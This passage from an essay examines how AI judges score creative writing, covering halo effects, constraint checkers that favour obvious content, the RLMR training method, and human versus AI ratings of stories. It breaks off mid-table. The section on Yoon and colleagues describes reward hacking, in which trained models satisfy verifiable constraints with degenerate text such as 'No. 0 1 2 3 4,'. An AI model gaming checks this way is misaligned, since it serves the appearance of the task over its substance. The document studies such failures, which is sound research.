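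The judges also differ in strictness, by as much as 219 points on a scale of 1,000 for the Portuguese essays. Pooling marks from several judges before calculating a correlation therefore raises it, even if no judge shows a halo effect, because strict judges give low marks for both craft and elements and lenient judges give high marks for both.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar pattern in chatbot answers. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one underlying factor, while the scores for conciseness mostly did not. This doesn't settle the cause, because better answers may really have been better in all three respects. An experiment on stories could go further by removing the key from a finished story, changing as little else as possible, and seeing whether the marks for character fall.

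A halo effect would help story B, which would overtake A if admiration for the prose raised its marks on the five oblique elements from 4 to 4.3. The greater risk is that a judge who likes familiar stories forms a better general impression of them and so raises all 18 marks, which no choice of p will correct.

### When nearly every story passes

A question on which every story gets the same mark does not affect the ranking, whatever its weight. Suppose craft averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 points across stories, while element averages, bunched near the top, have one of only 0.1. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.36 and 0.04. If the two averages vary independently, the elements account for about 1 per cent of the variance in a plain weighted average, despite having 40 per cent of the weight.

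A story with 8.5 on every craft question and 9 on every element scores 8.70 under version 4's formula. If the judges give one element 4 because the story only hints at it, the score falls to 8.46. Making up the loss would take about 0.4 more points on each of the eight craft questions. Once most stories meet every constraint, the element questions barely distinguish among them, but a writer who takes a risk with one element can still lose a noticeable fraction of a point.

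WritingBench provides some evidence that requirements are easier to meet than the rest of a task. On tasks that specified a style, GPT-4o averaged 6.9 across all five criteria but 8.0 on the criteria about style. The gap was smaller for format (7.0 and 7.5), and there was none for length. By 2026 the total scores of leading models had also moved close together. In *POLARIS*, one AI judge gave GPT-5.4 9.59 out of 10 on WritingBench and Claude Opus 4.6 9.45. Another judge, from the same company as the first, gave them 9.16 and 9.28, reversing their order.

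EQ-Bench had the same problem when scores on its second version no longer separated the best models. For the third version, its developers chose prompts on subjects that models handle badly, such as humour, romance and the layout of physical spaces. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) attributes the ceiling to marking texts one at a time against a rubric. On three of four sets of tasks, differences between ten leading models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variance in marks. With differences this small, a slight but consistent preference in the judge could decide the ranking.

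### Even marks and predictable stories

Version 4's formula favours stories with even marks, but a story with even marks need not be predictable. A strange story that gets 8 on every question ties with story A, however conventional A is. The square roots can also count against predictable fiction. Suppose one of the eight craft questions is about originality, as one of version 1's six was. Story C, a polished tale of an inherited house and a box of letters, gets 4 for originality and 8.5 for everything else. Its plain weighted average is 8.16, but its power mean is 8.10 because the power mean penalises uneven marks, and C's marks are uneven only because of its low score for originality.

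Story C nevertheless scores higher than both A and B under the power mean. It is weak on only one question, which carries 7.5 per cent of the weight, while B's five oblique elements carry 20 per cent between them. Doubling the weight on originality and shrinking the other weights in proportion would lower C's score to 7.72 and put it last.

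## Does checking constraints favour the most obvious choices?

Story B lost marks because it never showed its brass key, and readers had to infer the key from a door that stayed shut. Those marks were invented, but there is a general argument that real checkers would treat such a story the same way, so checking constraints pushes fiction toward default content. A writer can meet almost any constraint in many ways, but the most obvious way to use a brass key is to have someone find it and open a locked box. A model is more likely to write that than to imply a key, and a checker is more likely to recognise it. If a developer keeps only the stories that pass, or trains a model on them, locked boxes will become more common, even if the stories with implied keys were just as good and met the brief just as well.

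### From one key to ten elements

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Among the stories that pass, the share with a given use of the key is proportional to how often the model writes that use multiplied by how often the checker passes it. Suppose a model uses the key obviously in 80 stories out of 100 and obliquely in 20, and the checker passes 95 per cent of the obvious uses but only 70 per cent of the oblique ones. Then 76 stories with obvious uses and 14 with oblique ones pass, so the obvious share rises from 80 to about 84 per cent.

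That is a small change, but the penalty grows quickly when a story must include many elements. If the checks are independent, a story that uses all ten elements in obvious ways passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, while one that uses them all obliquely passes with probability 0.70¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Making just one of the ten uses oblique lowers the chance from 60 to 44 per cent. Repeated retraining also adds to the effect. If a developer checks only the key, retrains the model to match the stories that passed, and does this five times, oblique uses fall from 20 per cent of stories to about 5.

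The result is weaker under other assumptions. The 3 per cent figure requires the checker's mistakes to be unrelated. If a checker detects either everything a story implies or none of it, ten oblique uses pass 70 per cent of the time, the same rate as one. A score that credits each element separately is also more lenient, since the obvious story would earn 9.5 out of ten on average and the oblique story 7. And if most readers can't find the key either, the checker is right to fail the story.

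### What counts as a pass

Some checks don't favour obvious choices. A program that counts words treats strange and conventional stories alike, and one that searches for "brass key" accepts any story containing those words. Obvious uses of a required element gain an advantage over oblique ones when an AI judge has to interpret the text.

Some developers write that gap into the judge's instructions. The checklist prompt in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, gives 1 for fulfilling an item directly, 0.5 for fulfilling it implicitly, and 0 if there is any uncertainty. A verifier prompt in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) includes the instruction to be "strict and literal, not aspirational". Neither prompt is for fiction, and strictness sensibly guards against a judge that passes everything. But such rules would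 halve or remove the credit for the implied key if applied to story B.

High overall agreement between constraint checkers is weak evidence that they judge borderline cases reliably. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) compares programs with an AI judge on 2,981 checks of generated ideas. The two agreed in 96.3 per cent of cases, but nearly all of these were clear passes. Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16 for identifying ideas that stretched or violated a constraint. Kappa tends to be low when failures are rare, and it can't be used to determine which checker was wrong. But oblique uses of a constraint would fall among the borderline cases, where the evidence of agreement is weakest.

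None of these papers measured how often a checker misses an oblique use in a story. To replace the invented 95 and 70 per cent with real figures, researchers would need to collect stories that readers agree include the key, some naming it and some only implying it, and count how many of each kind a checker passes.

Even a large gap would mainly encourage explicit stories, which need not be conventional. The brothers who stake a key at cards every night of a frozen January use it oddly, but the story names the key, so any competent checker should pass it. A writer with a strange idea can often satisfy the checker with one plain sentence. The argument applies to plots only where an object's familiar use is also the easiest to recognise.

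### Constraints that force a writer off familiar paths

People have long argued the opposite, that constraints make writers more inventive by ruling out the first idea that comes to mind. The psychologist Catrinel Haught-Tromp called this the Green Eggs and Ham hypothesis, after the children's book that Dr. Seuss wrote with only fifty different words. In experiments published in 2017, people wrote two-line rhymes for occasions such as birthdays, and raters found the rhymes more creative when the writers had to include a given noun. Writers can't use a standard birthday rhyme if they have to include an unrelated noun. But these experiments tested the effect of having a constraint, not the effect of selecting texts that pass a checker.

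Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) built the *CS4* benchmark on a similar premise. A model asked for a story about a dragon can retell the best dragon story in its training data. It has fewer stories to borrow from if the prompt also requires love and the sea, and it may have none if there are dozens of constraints. If a model's stories get much worse as the constraints accumulate, the researchers take that as a sign that it had been relying on borrowed material.

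They started with 100 story ideas and had GPT-4 write 39 constraints for each. For half the ideas, GPT-4 worked from the idea alone. For the other half, it extracted the constraints from a human-written story, so at least one story could satisfy them all. They limited the first set of ideas to realistic fiction because almost any list of constraints is easy to satisfy in a fantasy, where anything can happen. Each idea then became five prompts, with 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. GPT-4 wrote a base story without seeing the constraints, and six small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, revised it to satisfy the constraints in about 500 words.

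An AI judge, usually GPT-3.5, decided which constraints each story met and marked its coherence. The benchmark multiplies the share of constraints met by the coherence mark, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. These are the results for constraints taken from human stories:

| Model | 7 constraints | 39 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo Instruct | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
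| Gemma | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| OLMo SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Gemma trailed three of the other models with 7 constraints but led them all with 39. OLMo Instruct had further training on human preferences that OLMo SFT did not, and its lead over OLMo SFT shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 as the number of constraints grew. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference training had taught OLMo Instruct to choose better stories from its training data but did little to help it compose new ones.

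That is an inference, because CS4 measured compliance and coherence but did not compare the stories with the training data. A falling score might mean that a model had run out of familiar stories, or only that 39 constraints are hard to fit into 500 words. CS4 didn't test human writers on the same task. It also acknowledges that an original story that ignores the brief would score badly. Its scores therefore can't show whether a writer is departing from defaults or is merely good at following instructions.

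The researchers measured variety of wording in two ways: how evenly each model spread its probability over possible next words, and how many of its word sequences were distinct. For most models, neither changed much as constraints were added. The researchers think two effects may have cancelled out, with fewer training examples to draw on but more possible combinations of constraints.

A constraint can also narrow what models write without requiring any particular content. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models answered ten versions of a request to think of uses for something. The version that banned titles and colons produced less varied and less unusual ideas than any of the other nine. The required nouns were useful because they ruled out familiar ideas, which a ban on colons doesn't do.

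### Default stories that pass unseen checks

A constraint can move a story away from the default only if the default story doesn't already meet it. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the CS4 researchers, measured how often default stories meet constraints by having GPT-4.1 Mini write from the main task alone, without seeing any constraints. Its stories still met 30.1 per cent of constraints extracted from a single human-written story, and 60.5 per cent of the more general constraints describing what two similar human stories had in common.

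For example, a constraint from a single story asked for the prince's chambers after the king's outburst, with broken fine china and scented candles. The general version asked the writer to begin by establishing the setting, which most stories do anyway. If the brief asks for what the model would have written unprompted, a conventional story earns most of the marks without any effort to comply. Checking can then reward default content even when the checker misses nothing, which is a simpler mechanism than the one the recognisability argument proposes.

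Sharma and colleagues replaced the constraints that the default stories had met with harder ones, then gave the revised lists to nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories met 89.6 per cent of the specific constraints and 91.7 per cent of the general ones, averaged over two AI judges. To test whether the constraints had shaped each story or only added surface detail, they had GPT-4.1 Mini summarise it to a quarter of its length and checked the summary against the same constraints. The figures fell to 25.9 and 44.4 per cent. They call the difference superficial compliance, and suspect that models often copy a constraint's wording into the text.

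Part of the fall is unavoidable, because 125 words can't hold as many details as 500. When GPT-5 Mini wrote 125-word stories from scratch, it met 63.9 per cent of the specific constraints, against 94.6 per cent at full length and 56.2 per cent in summaries. Brevity therefore explains most of its loss, but less than half of the loss for Llama-3 8B, a weaker model. The researchers ran no such comparison for Claude, so the superficial share of its loss is unknown.

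The two judges' pass rates also diverged when the stories were reduced to summaries without the details. The judges passed 90.4 and 88.7 per cent of the specific constraints on Claude Sonnet 4.5's full stories, but 34.8 and 16.9 per cent on the summaries. This fits the idea that judges agree about what a text spells out and differ about the rest, although a summary that omits a detail isn't the same as a story that implies one.

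Copying complicates the link between compliance and defaults. A model that repeats the phrase about china and candles complies with the least possible invention, yet the resulting scene is not one it would have written unprompted. The unusual content comes from the brief, so every model given that brief will include the same broken china, and a checker can't distinguish this from invention. The same holds for the three-word story task in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and LLMs* (Ismayilzada, 2024). The words "stamp", "letter" and "send" practically supply a plot, and one sample story is about posting a letter to an aunt. "Gloom", "payment" and "exist" have no ready-made plot, so a writer must invent a connection, but a check for the three words would give a good connection and a clumsy one the same credit.

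### Training on quality and compliance together

The checks discussed so far only graded stories, but in *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used constraint checks in training, together with a reward for good writing. They trained the writing reward model on 200,000 human choices between pairs of responses. To check constraints, they prompted another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to turn each brief into a checklist and pass a draft only if it satisfied every item. They chose this all-or-nothing rule because they consider a partly compliant text no more useful than one that fails completely. Under the same rule, ten oblique uses had a 3 per cent chance of all passing.

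Reinforcement learning favours drafts that beat their group's average, so the writing reward alone could make a beautiful draft that breaks the word limit more probable. RLMR prevents this by subtracting a penalty from every draft that fails the checklist:

penalty = (n × best failing score + n × margin − sum of all scores) ÷ (n − number of failing drafts)

Here n is the number of drafts, and the margin is how far below the new average the best failing draft must end up. In the researchers' example, three drafts' scores sum to 19, the only failing draft has a score of 8, and the margin is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) ÷ 2 = 4. This lowers the failing draft's score to 4 and the group's average to 5, so training makes that draft less probable despite its good prose. If all the drafts fail, the program discards the group. A story with an implied key would therefore count as a bad example whenever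 the checker missed the key and passed another draft.

The researchers compared this method with three others on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench scores are out of 10. WriteEval scores are the percentage of responses that an AI judge preferred to a reference response. Experts had chosen the reference from responses by six leading models. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions.

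| Reward used in training | WritingBench | WriteEval (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Checker only | 5.73 | 1.24 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Plain average of both | 7.13 | 6.40 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

(The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the quality-only model on WritingBench.) Training on the checker alone made the writing worse. Training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, partly because its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. RLMR improved both writing and instruction following. In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, people preferred RLMR's responses to the quality-only model's in 45.5 per cent of comparisons, and to the plain-average model's in 33.5 per cent. The rest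 were ties or losses.

One case seems to fit the recognisability argument. The models had to write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, opening and closing with two prescribed sentences. The model trained on the plain average included both, but the researchers found the text between them formulaic and mechanical, and the letter got 2 points out of 5. The quality-only model wrote a warmer letter but left out the opening sentence, and got 3. RLMR, which treated constraints most strictly, produced the letter that the researchers liked best, and got 4. So strict checking doesn't have to make writing formulaic when a separate reward for quality counteracts it.

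The results are weak evidence about fiction. Only 51 of the 890 WriteEval prompts ask for fiction or stories, and many of the others call for documents such as contracts and business plans, which should follow conventions. Liao and colleagues measured quality and compliance, but not whether the texts became more conventional or more alike.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measure predictability, though again not in stories. They trained small models on general requests with added constraints that a program could verify. Averaged over five set-ups, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 per cent, while an AI judge's mark for how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an existing model, met an instruction to include exactly five numbers in an explanation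 by writing only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

After training on the checks, the models' answers were less predictable than before, as measured by the probability the starting model assigned them when given the request without the constraints. The recognisability argument depends on the easiest passing answer being one the model would readily write, but the easiest way to meet a demand such as five numbers may be a text that nobody would write for any other reason.

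Yoon and colleagues then tried rewarding probability directly, and the model began repeating phrases, much as the most probable texts do in the likelihood trap. A moderate version worked better. It gave a small bonus to passing answers whose probability lay between those of the starting model's answers with and without the constraints, and no reward at all to answers above that range. Constraint satisfaction rose to only 34.64 per cent, but quality held at 4.59. As with the summaries trained on ROUGE, some pull toward ordinary wording kept a crude target from degrading the text.

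### Ten required elements and the people who read the results

Mazur's story benchmark is based on a premise like CS4's. According to an early description, *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark*, a wide variety of random elements ensures that models write diverse stories rather than repetitive ones. Mazur has been less hopeful that people enjoy the stories.

In February 2026 Mazur, who built the benchmark, presented six stories as close to the best that AI could then write. A panel of language models had refined them through hundreds of edits, ratings, comparisons and debates. In a forum exchange, a critic called the stories "super LLM-y in a bad way" and quoted Mazur's earlier comment that working in ten required elements "almost never leads to stories a human would enjoy". Mazur replied that language models treat these kinds of stories as the pinnacle and "don't actually rate an unconstrained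 story more highly".

If ten random elements spoil a story for people but don't lower AI judges' ratings, the judges are overlooking a fault that matters to readers. But the unconstrained story may have had other faults, perhaps the default content that the elements would have displaced, and the judges could have been right to rate it no higher. Mazur also didn't report that the judges rated it lower, as one would expect if they gave extra credit for fitting in the elements. The comment doesn't include scores or the number of stories compared. Choosing between these explanations would require stories written from the same premises with and without the ten elements, rated by both AI judges and people who don't know which stories had a list to satisfy.

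## Do AI judges prefer predictable stories?

If Mazur is right that working in ten random elements spoils a story for people but not for AI judges, people and AI judges must be responding to different things. One way to identify those things is to have both groups mark the same stories, as Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) did in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, using 100 stories by people and 100 by AI models.

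### Two hundred stories and one judge

The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post story ideas and others write the stories. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each wrote 20 stories from other ideas on the forum. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that had written none of them. It marked every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with a separate request for each quality, because early trials with a single request had produced marks that rose and fell together. A group of 115 people marked the stories on the same qualities. Neither they nor the judge knew who had written what. These are the average marks for six of the qualities:

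| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People saw little difference between the two sets, giving the AI stories significantly higher marks only for elaboration and authenticity. The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and on six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story a 5.

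The ranking claim is that the more default of two equally good stories scores higher. Readers rated the two sets about equally, so the judge's preference is roughly what the claim predicts. But a story by an AI model isn't necessarily a default story, and the study didn't measure how conventional the plots were. The judge may instead have liked clean prose. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could choose to read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some readers may have seen them in smoother prose than the originals.

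The judge's marks were also too close to the maximum of 5 to reveal much. Human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the AI stories could lead by at most 0.10. They did so because every AI story received a 5, which means the scores can't be used to choose among them.

Tutone and colleagues checked whether the judge and the readers ranked the human stories in a similar order. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of stories and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

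The correlation for surprise is weaker evidence against the judge than it looks. The judge's marks for surprise averaged 4.77, so at least three-quarters of them must have been 5s, which leaves few differences to compare. Each story also had only about two human ratings, and two readers can easily disagree about whether a twist worked. Both problems push a correlation toward zero. But the judge's marks for creativity and elaboration were even closer to the maximum, and they still correlated somewhat with the readers' marks, so the judge does seem to have been worse at recognising surprise than at recognising detail.

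Readers who found a story creative also tended to find it novel, original and surprising. The AI judge's marks for creativity, however, correlated most strongly with its marks for elaboration and not at all with its marks for surprise.

### Did the judge like probable wording?

Tutone and colleagues calculated each story's perplexity under the judge itself. Across all 200 stories, the judge tended to give higher marks on all 11 qualities, including originality, to stories with lower perplexity, meaning wording it could predict more easily. The relationship was weak for surprise and creativity and moderate for originality and novelty.

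A judge with a taste for probable wording would produce this pattern. So would a judge that liked AI stories for some other reason, if those stories also happened to have lower perplexity. Looking within each set of stories helps to separate the two possibilities. Among the AI stories, the relationship was very weakly positive, which counts against a general taste for probable wording, though the judge's marks hardly varied there. Among the human stories, it was still negative. (For these comparisons, the researchers measured perplexity with a smaller Llama model.)

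A human story can have high perplexity because it is inventive or because it is muddled, and a sensible judge would mark it down only for being muddled. The readers' scores also fell slightly as perplexity rose, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. Some of the AI judge's apparent preference for probable text may therefore come from marking down confusing prose, as people do. The ratings in the likelihood-trap experiment also suggested this.

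### A judge that preferred human plots

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, got the opposite result with a different judge and different texts. They used 150 plots written by people, some of them film synopses from websites, and 150 written by language models. They labelled all the human plots creative and all the AI plots uncreative, because earlier research had found that AI narratives had less varied story arcs and worse pacing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the plots from 1 to 5 on criteria including logic and originality. The human plots averaged 2.69 and the AI plots 2.02.

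The researchers compared the judge with three automatic measures. The Creativity Index estimates how much of a text's wording doesn't appear in a large collection of web pages. The human plots scored 0.72 and the AI plots 0.53. Syntactic templates are sequences of parts of speech that recur across texts. At least one common template appeared in 96.7 per cent of the AI plots and 77.3 per cent of the human plots. Many AI plots introduced a twist with nearly the same sentence, in which someone's life or journey "takes a turn when" that person meets somebody.

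Perplexity did not separate the two groups. The AI plots had slightly higher perplexity (7.36 against 7.03), but the ranges overlapped heavily. Because perplexity is calculated one text at a time, it can miss a sentence that recurs across many plots.

Lu and colleagues were unimpressed by the judge. When they counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, just 3 of the 300 plots passed, all of them written by people. Claude's main fault in this test was therefore that it marked too harshly, whereas Llama had marked too generously. A more serious problem was that, over three runs, Claude's evaluations of the same item agreed only 40 per cent of the time. The researchers had also tried several models and prompts and reported the combination that worked best, so a judge chosen without such tests might do worse.

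Differences in the judges, the criteria and the models that wrote the texts could all help explain why Claude preferred human plots and Llama preferred AI stories. Perhaps the most important difference is that a synopsis consists mostly of plot. If AI stories score well because of their prose, little of that strength would show in a synopsis. Having both judges mark both sets of texts would show how much of the difference comes from the judge.

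Tutone and colleagues call Llama's preference "self-preference bias", but strictly the term means that a judge favours text it wrote, and Llama wrote none of these stories. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on translating wordplay, summarises earlier research as showing that judges sometimes favour text from their own model family, while the evidence for a broader bias toward AI text is mixed. A developer can avoid self-preference by using another company's model as the judge, but this won't help if every judge favours something that all models' stories have in common. A preference for probable wording could also produce self-preference, since a model usually assigns high probability to its own text.

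### Pairs of stories with the same kind of author

Human and AI stories differ in so many ways that a judge's preference for one or the other is hard to interpret. Two benchmarks avoid this problem by asking judges to choose between texts by the same kind of author.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests AI judges on pairs of human-written stories that answer the same prompt on the WritingPrompts forum. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Early stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner had appeared later. They also removed pairs until the longer story won no more often than the shorter one. This left 2,480 pairs for testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, picked the readers' favourite 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Small open models scored 56 to 60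 per cent. The best reward models, which the researchers trained on 43,827 older pairs, reached 78 per cent.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see why stories won. Winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, as in a story about a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losers were dry or confusing. A judge that strongly disliked surprise would struggle to match the readers' preferences 73 per cent of the time. However, the judge may have chosen many of the winners because they were clearer, regardless of any twist.

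*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests the recognition of creative writing more directly. The benchmark uses texts that 20 language models wrote in English and Chinese. Trained annotators marked each text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and 2 meant competent "but predictable and lacking in originality". The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and paired the rest, excluding pairs that differed greatly in length. Among the English pairs, the median mark was 3 for the preferred text and 2 for the other. The judge therefore typically had to choose between a creative text and a competent, predictable one.

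Fourteen untrained judges chose the annotators' favourite 53.9 per cent of the time on average, little better than chance. A judge that consistently preferred predictable text would score far below 50 per cent. These judges' choices seem mostly unrelated to how creative the texts were. If a developer used such a judge to choose between two drafts, it would pick the creative one about half the time, so its choices would do little to make the writing more predictable.

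Some reward models may have leaned further toward the predictable text. The usual kind, which outputs a score without explanation, averaged 52.7 per cent. On English fiction, two of the four such models are listed at 33.9 per cent, so they preferred the less creative text about twice as often as the more creative one. But the two models' English results are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so perhaps only one of them scored this low. Another model of the same kind got 62.9 per cent on English fiction.

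The best reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning before it chooses. It was right on 81.8 per cent of all English pairs and 89.6 per cent of the English fiction pairs. Reasoning alone doesn't explain its accuracy, because two related models that also reason first got only 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English. In LitBench, training reward models to reason first lowered their best accuracy to 72 per cent.

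The gap between LitBench's 73 per cent and WritingPreferenceBench's 53.9 per cent is partly due to comparing the best judge's score on the first with an average on the second. The best untrained judge on WritingPreferenceBench, Doubao-1.5-Pro, got 68.7 per cent in English. WritingPreferenceBench's questions were also harder. Amateur forum stories can differ in clarity and competence as well as imagination, and a judge can use any of these differences, but WritingPreferenceBench removes the most obvious ones. It also covers other kinds of writing, such as advertising copy, and its trained annotators may not want the same things as forum readers.

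### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's GPT models often gave nonsense high marks, which they would not do if they simply liked plain and probable text. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report from the news agency AFP, describes the tests. Heilig began with three short sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. Heilig asked the models many times to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

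One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The models rated it highly and consistently rated nonsense above the simple text. Heilig published a first experiment in August 2025, and by March 2026 had tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The preference persisted even when the models used reasoning. After the first experiment, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment" and suspected that OpenAI had changed the model to recognise them.

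Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, agreed that such text can short-circuit an AI's judgment, but said, "it's just not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings". This objection is reasonable, and having people rate the same sentences would help to answer it. The AFP report mentions no human ratings or average scores, so the size of the effect is also unclear. The simple text is a weak baseline, since many readers would give three flat sentences about a man in the rain a low mark for literary quality, though they might still not rate the nonsense higher.

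The result recalls e-rater's high marks for the BABEL essays, but a modern judge's high marks may not come from rare words. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took five passages by famous authors, damaged them in various ways and had DeepSeek R1 mark the results out of 10. Replacing the vocabulary with simpler words lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average. Simplifying the sentence structure lowered it by 2.8, and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3. The effect of a generic voice depended heavily on the author, with Virginia Woolf's passage losing 5.7 points and George Orwell's only 0.4.

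These results are also evidence against a preference for predictable text, because making distinctive prose more generic lowered its marks. In a related test, news writing got 6 out of 10, while well-known literary prose mostly got 9 or 10. Fame may have raised some of the literary marks. In a set of 30 texts, the model identified the author or the work in six, all of them literature or celebrated journalism. The four literary passages it recognised averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. A passage may still be recognisable after its vocabulary is simplified, which could be why using simpler words lowered its marks so little.

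Moëll also noticed that the model praised vocabulary in its written reasoning, even though simpler words barely changed its scores. A judge's explanation therefore doesn't reliably show which features affect its score. Even if a judge credits a story's "fresh language", replacing that language might not change the score.

### Voice and tone before events

Heilig's nonsense has plenty of atmosphere and almost no events. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prioritize style when they plan a story. They wrote 200 possible story requirements, 50 each for events, characters, setting and style (such as voice, tone and the narrator's perspective). In the main version of the experiment, six models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families each chose 20 requirements from the full list, shown in random order without category labels. The researchers repeated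 this to collect 2,880 lists of 20.

The models chose requirements about style 1.78 times as often as requirements about events, setting 1.28 times as often, and characters about as often. In a list of 20, that is roughly seven requirements for style, five for setting and four each for characters and events. When the researchers told them to be creative, the models chose events 19 per cent less often than under a neutral instruction, characters 29 per cent less often and settings 36 per cent more often. Their preference for style did not change noticeably.

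A model might choose requirements one way and judge finished stories another. A preference for style also doesn't imply a preference for ornate prose, since a requirement about voice could call for a plain one. But if judges have similar priorities, a tired narrative voice will lower a story's score more than a tired plot. LitBench hints that this would be a mistake, since judges' verdicts were 14.8 per cent more likely to match the readers' choice when their explanations discussed the plot.

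### Probable text or familiar literary effects?

One explanation for these results is that AI judges favor text to which they assign high probability. Another is that they favor marks of literary style, such as dense metaphor and atmospheric description, which models also overproduce in their own stories. Under either explanation, we would expect Llama to favor AI stories over human ones.

Heilig's tests favour the second explanation. The report gives no perplexity figures, but the sentence about the haemorrhaging corpus would have a higher perplexity than one about a man walking down a street under almost any language model. The second explanation also fits Claude's preference for human plots, because a synopsis has little room for literary effects. The forced poetry in the *POLARIS* stories is some evidence that models overproduce these effects.

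None of these experiments tested the second explanation by counting metaphors or other literary effects in the stories and comparing the counts with the judges' marks. Without a count, "literary style" can mean whatever a judge happens to like. The WritingPreferenceBench results also fit this explanation less well. The annotators gave their top mark to texts with "stylistic flair", so judges attracted to style might have been expected to agree with them more often. Perhaps the judges saw flair in writing that the annotators found formulaic.

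The two explanations can also overlap, because the probability of a sentence depends on the model and the prompt. "The rain whispered its secrets to the window" may be improbable for a model trained mostly on ordinary web pages, but quite probable for a chatbot asked for a story. If chatbots write ornate prose by default, a judge that scores it highly is rewarding default content, even if the prose is surprising by a standard perplexity measure.

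An experiment could separate the explanations by varying ornament and probability independently. "He carried the door home on his head" is plain but hard to predict, while the whispering rain is ornate but familiar. Researchers could collect both probable and improbable passages in plain and ornate styles, measuring probability under the judge itself. They would then group passages that readers consider equally good and have the judge choose between pairs within each group. Using pairs avoids the problem of every passage getting a 5. A judge that favors probable text should choose the more probable of two equally ornate passages, while one that favors literary effects should choose the more ornate of two equally probable passages. A first attempt could use the stories and marks that Tutone and colleagues have published, counting the metaphors and checking whether perplexity still predicts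 the judge's marks among stories with similar counts.

That experiment would test only sentences, so a judge's preference in plots needs a separate test. Researchers could write the story of the inherited house and the story of the brothers' card game in the same style and at the same length, then revise both until readers thought them equally good. A judge that favours default plots would choose the inherited house. A judge that scored mainly on style would choose each about half the time, and its scores would not push a writer toward or away from the familiar plot.

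## Do human readers prefer surprising stories?

An AI judge is biased if it prefers a familiar story about an inherited house to an equally good one about a card game. But if most readers share that preference, the stories weren't equally good by readers' standards, and a higher score for the familiar one is accurate. Whether favoring familiar stories is a flaw in a score therefore depends on what people like, and people disagree about that with each other as well as with AI judges.

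### Experts and non-experts on the same stories

The three-word task described earlier ("stamp", "letter", "send") produced a sharp disagreement of this kind. Ismayilzada and colleagues gave it to 60 people and 60 language models, asking for at most five sentences and ruling out the obvious plot, such as stamping a letter and sending it. Three groups then rated the stories on a five-point scale. The experts were two graduate students in psychology with experience of creative writing, the non-experts were 96 people from an online research platform, and the AI judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. These are their average marks:

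| Judges | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, AI stories | Surprise, human stories | Surprise, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
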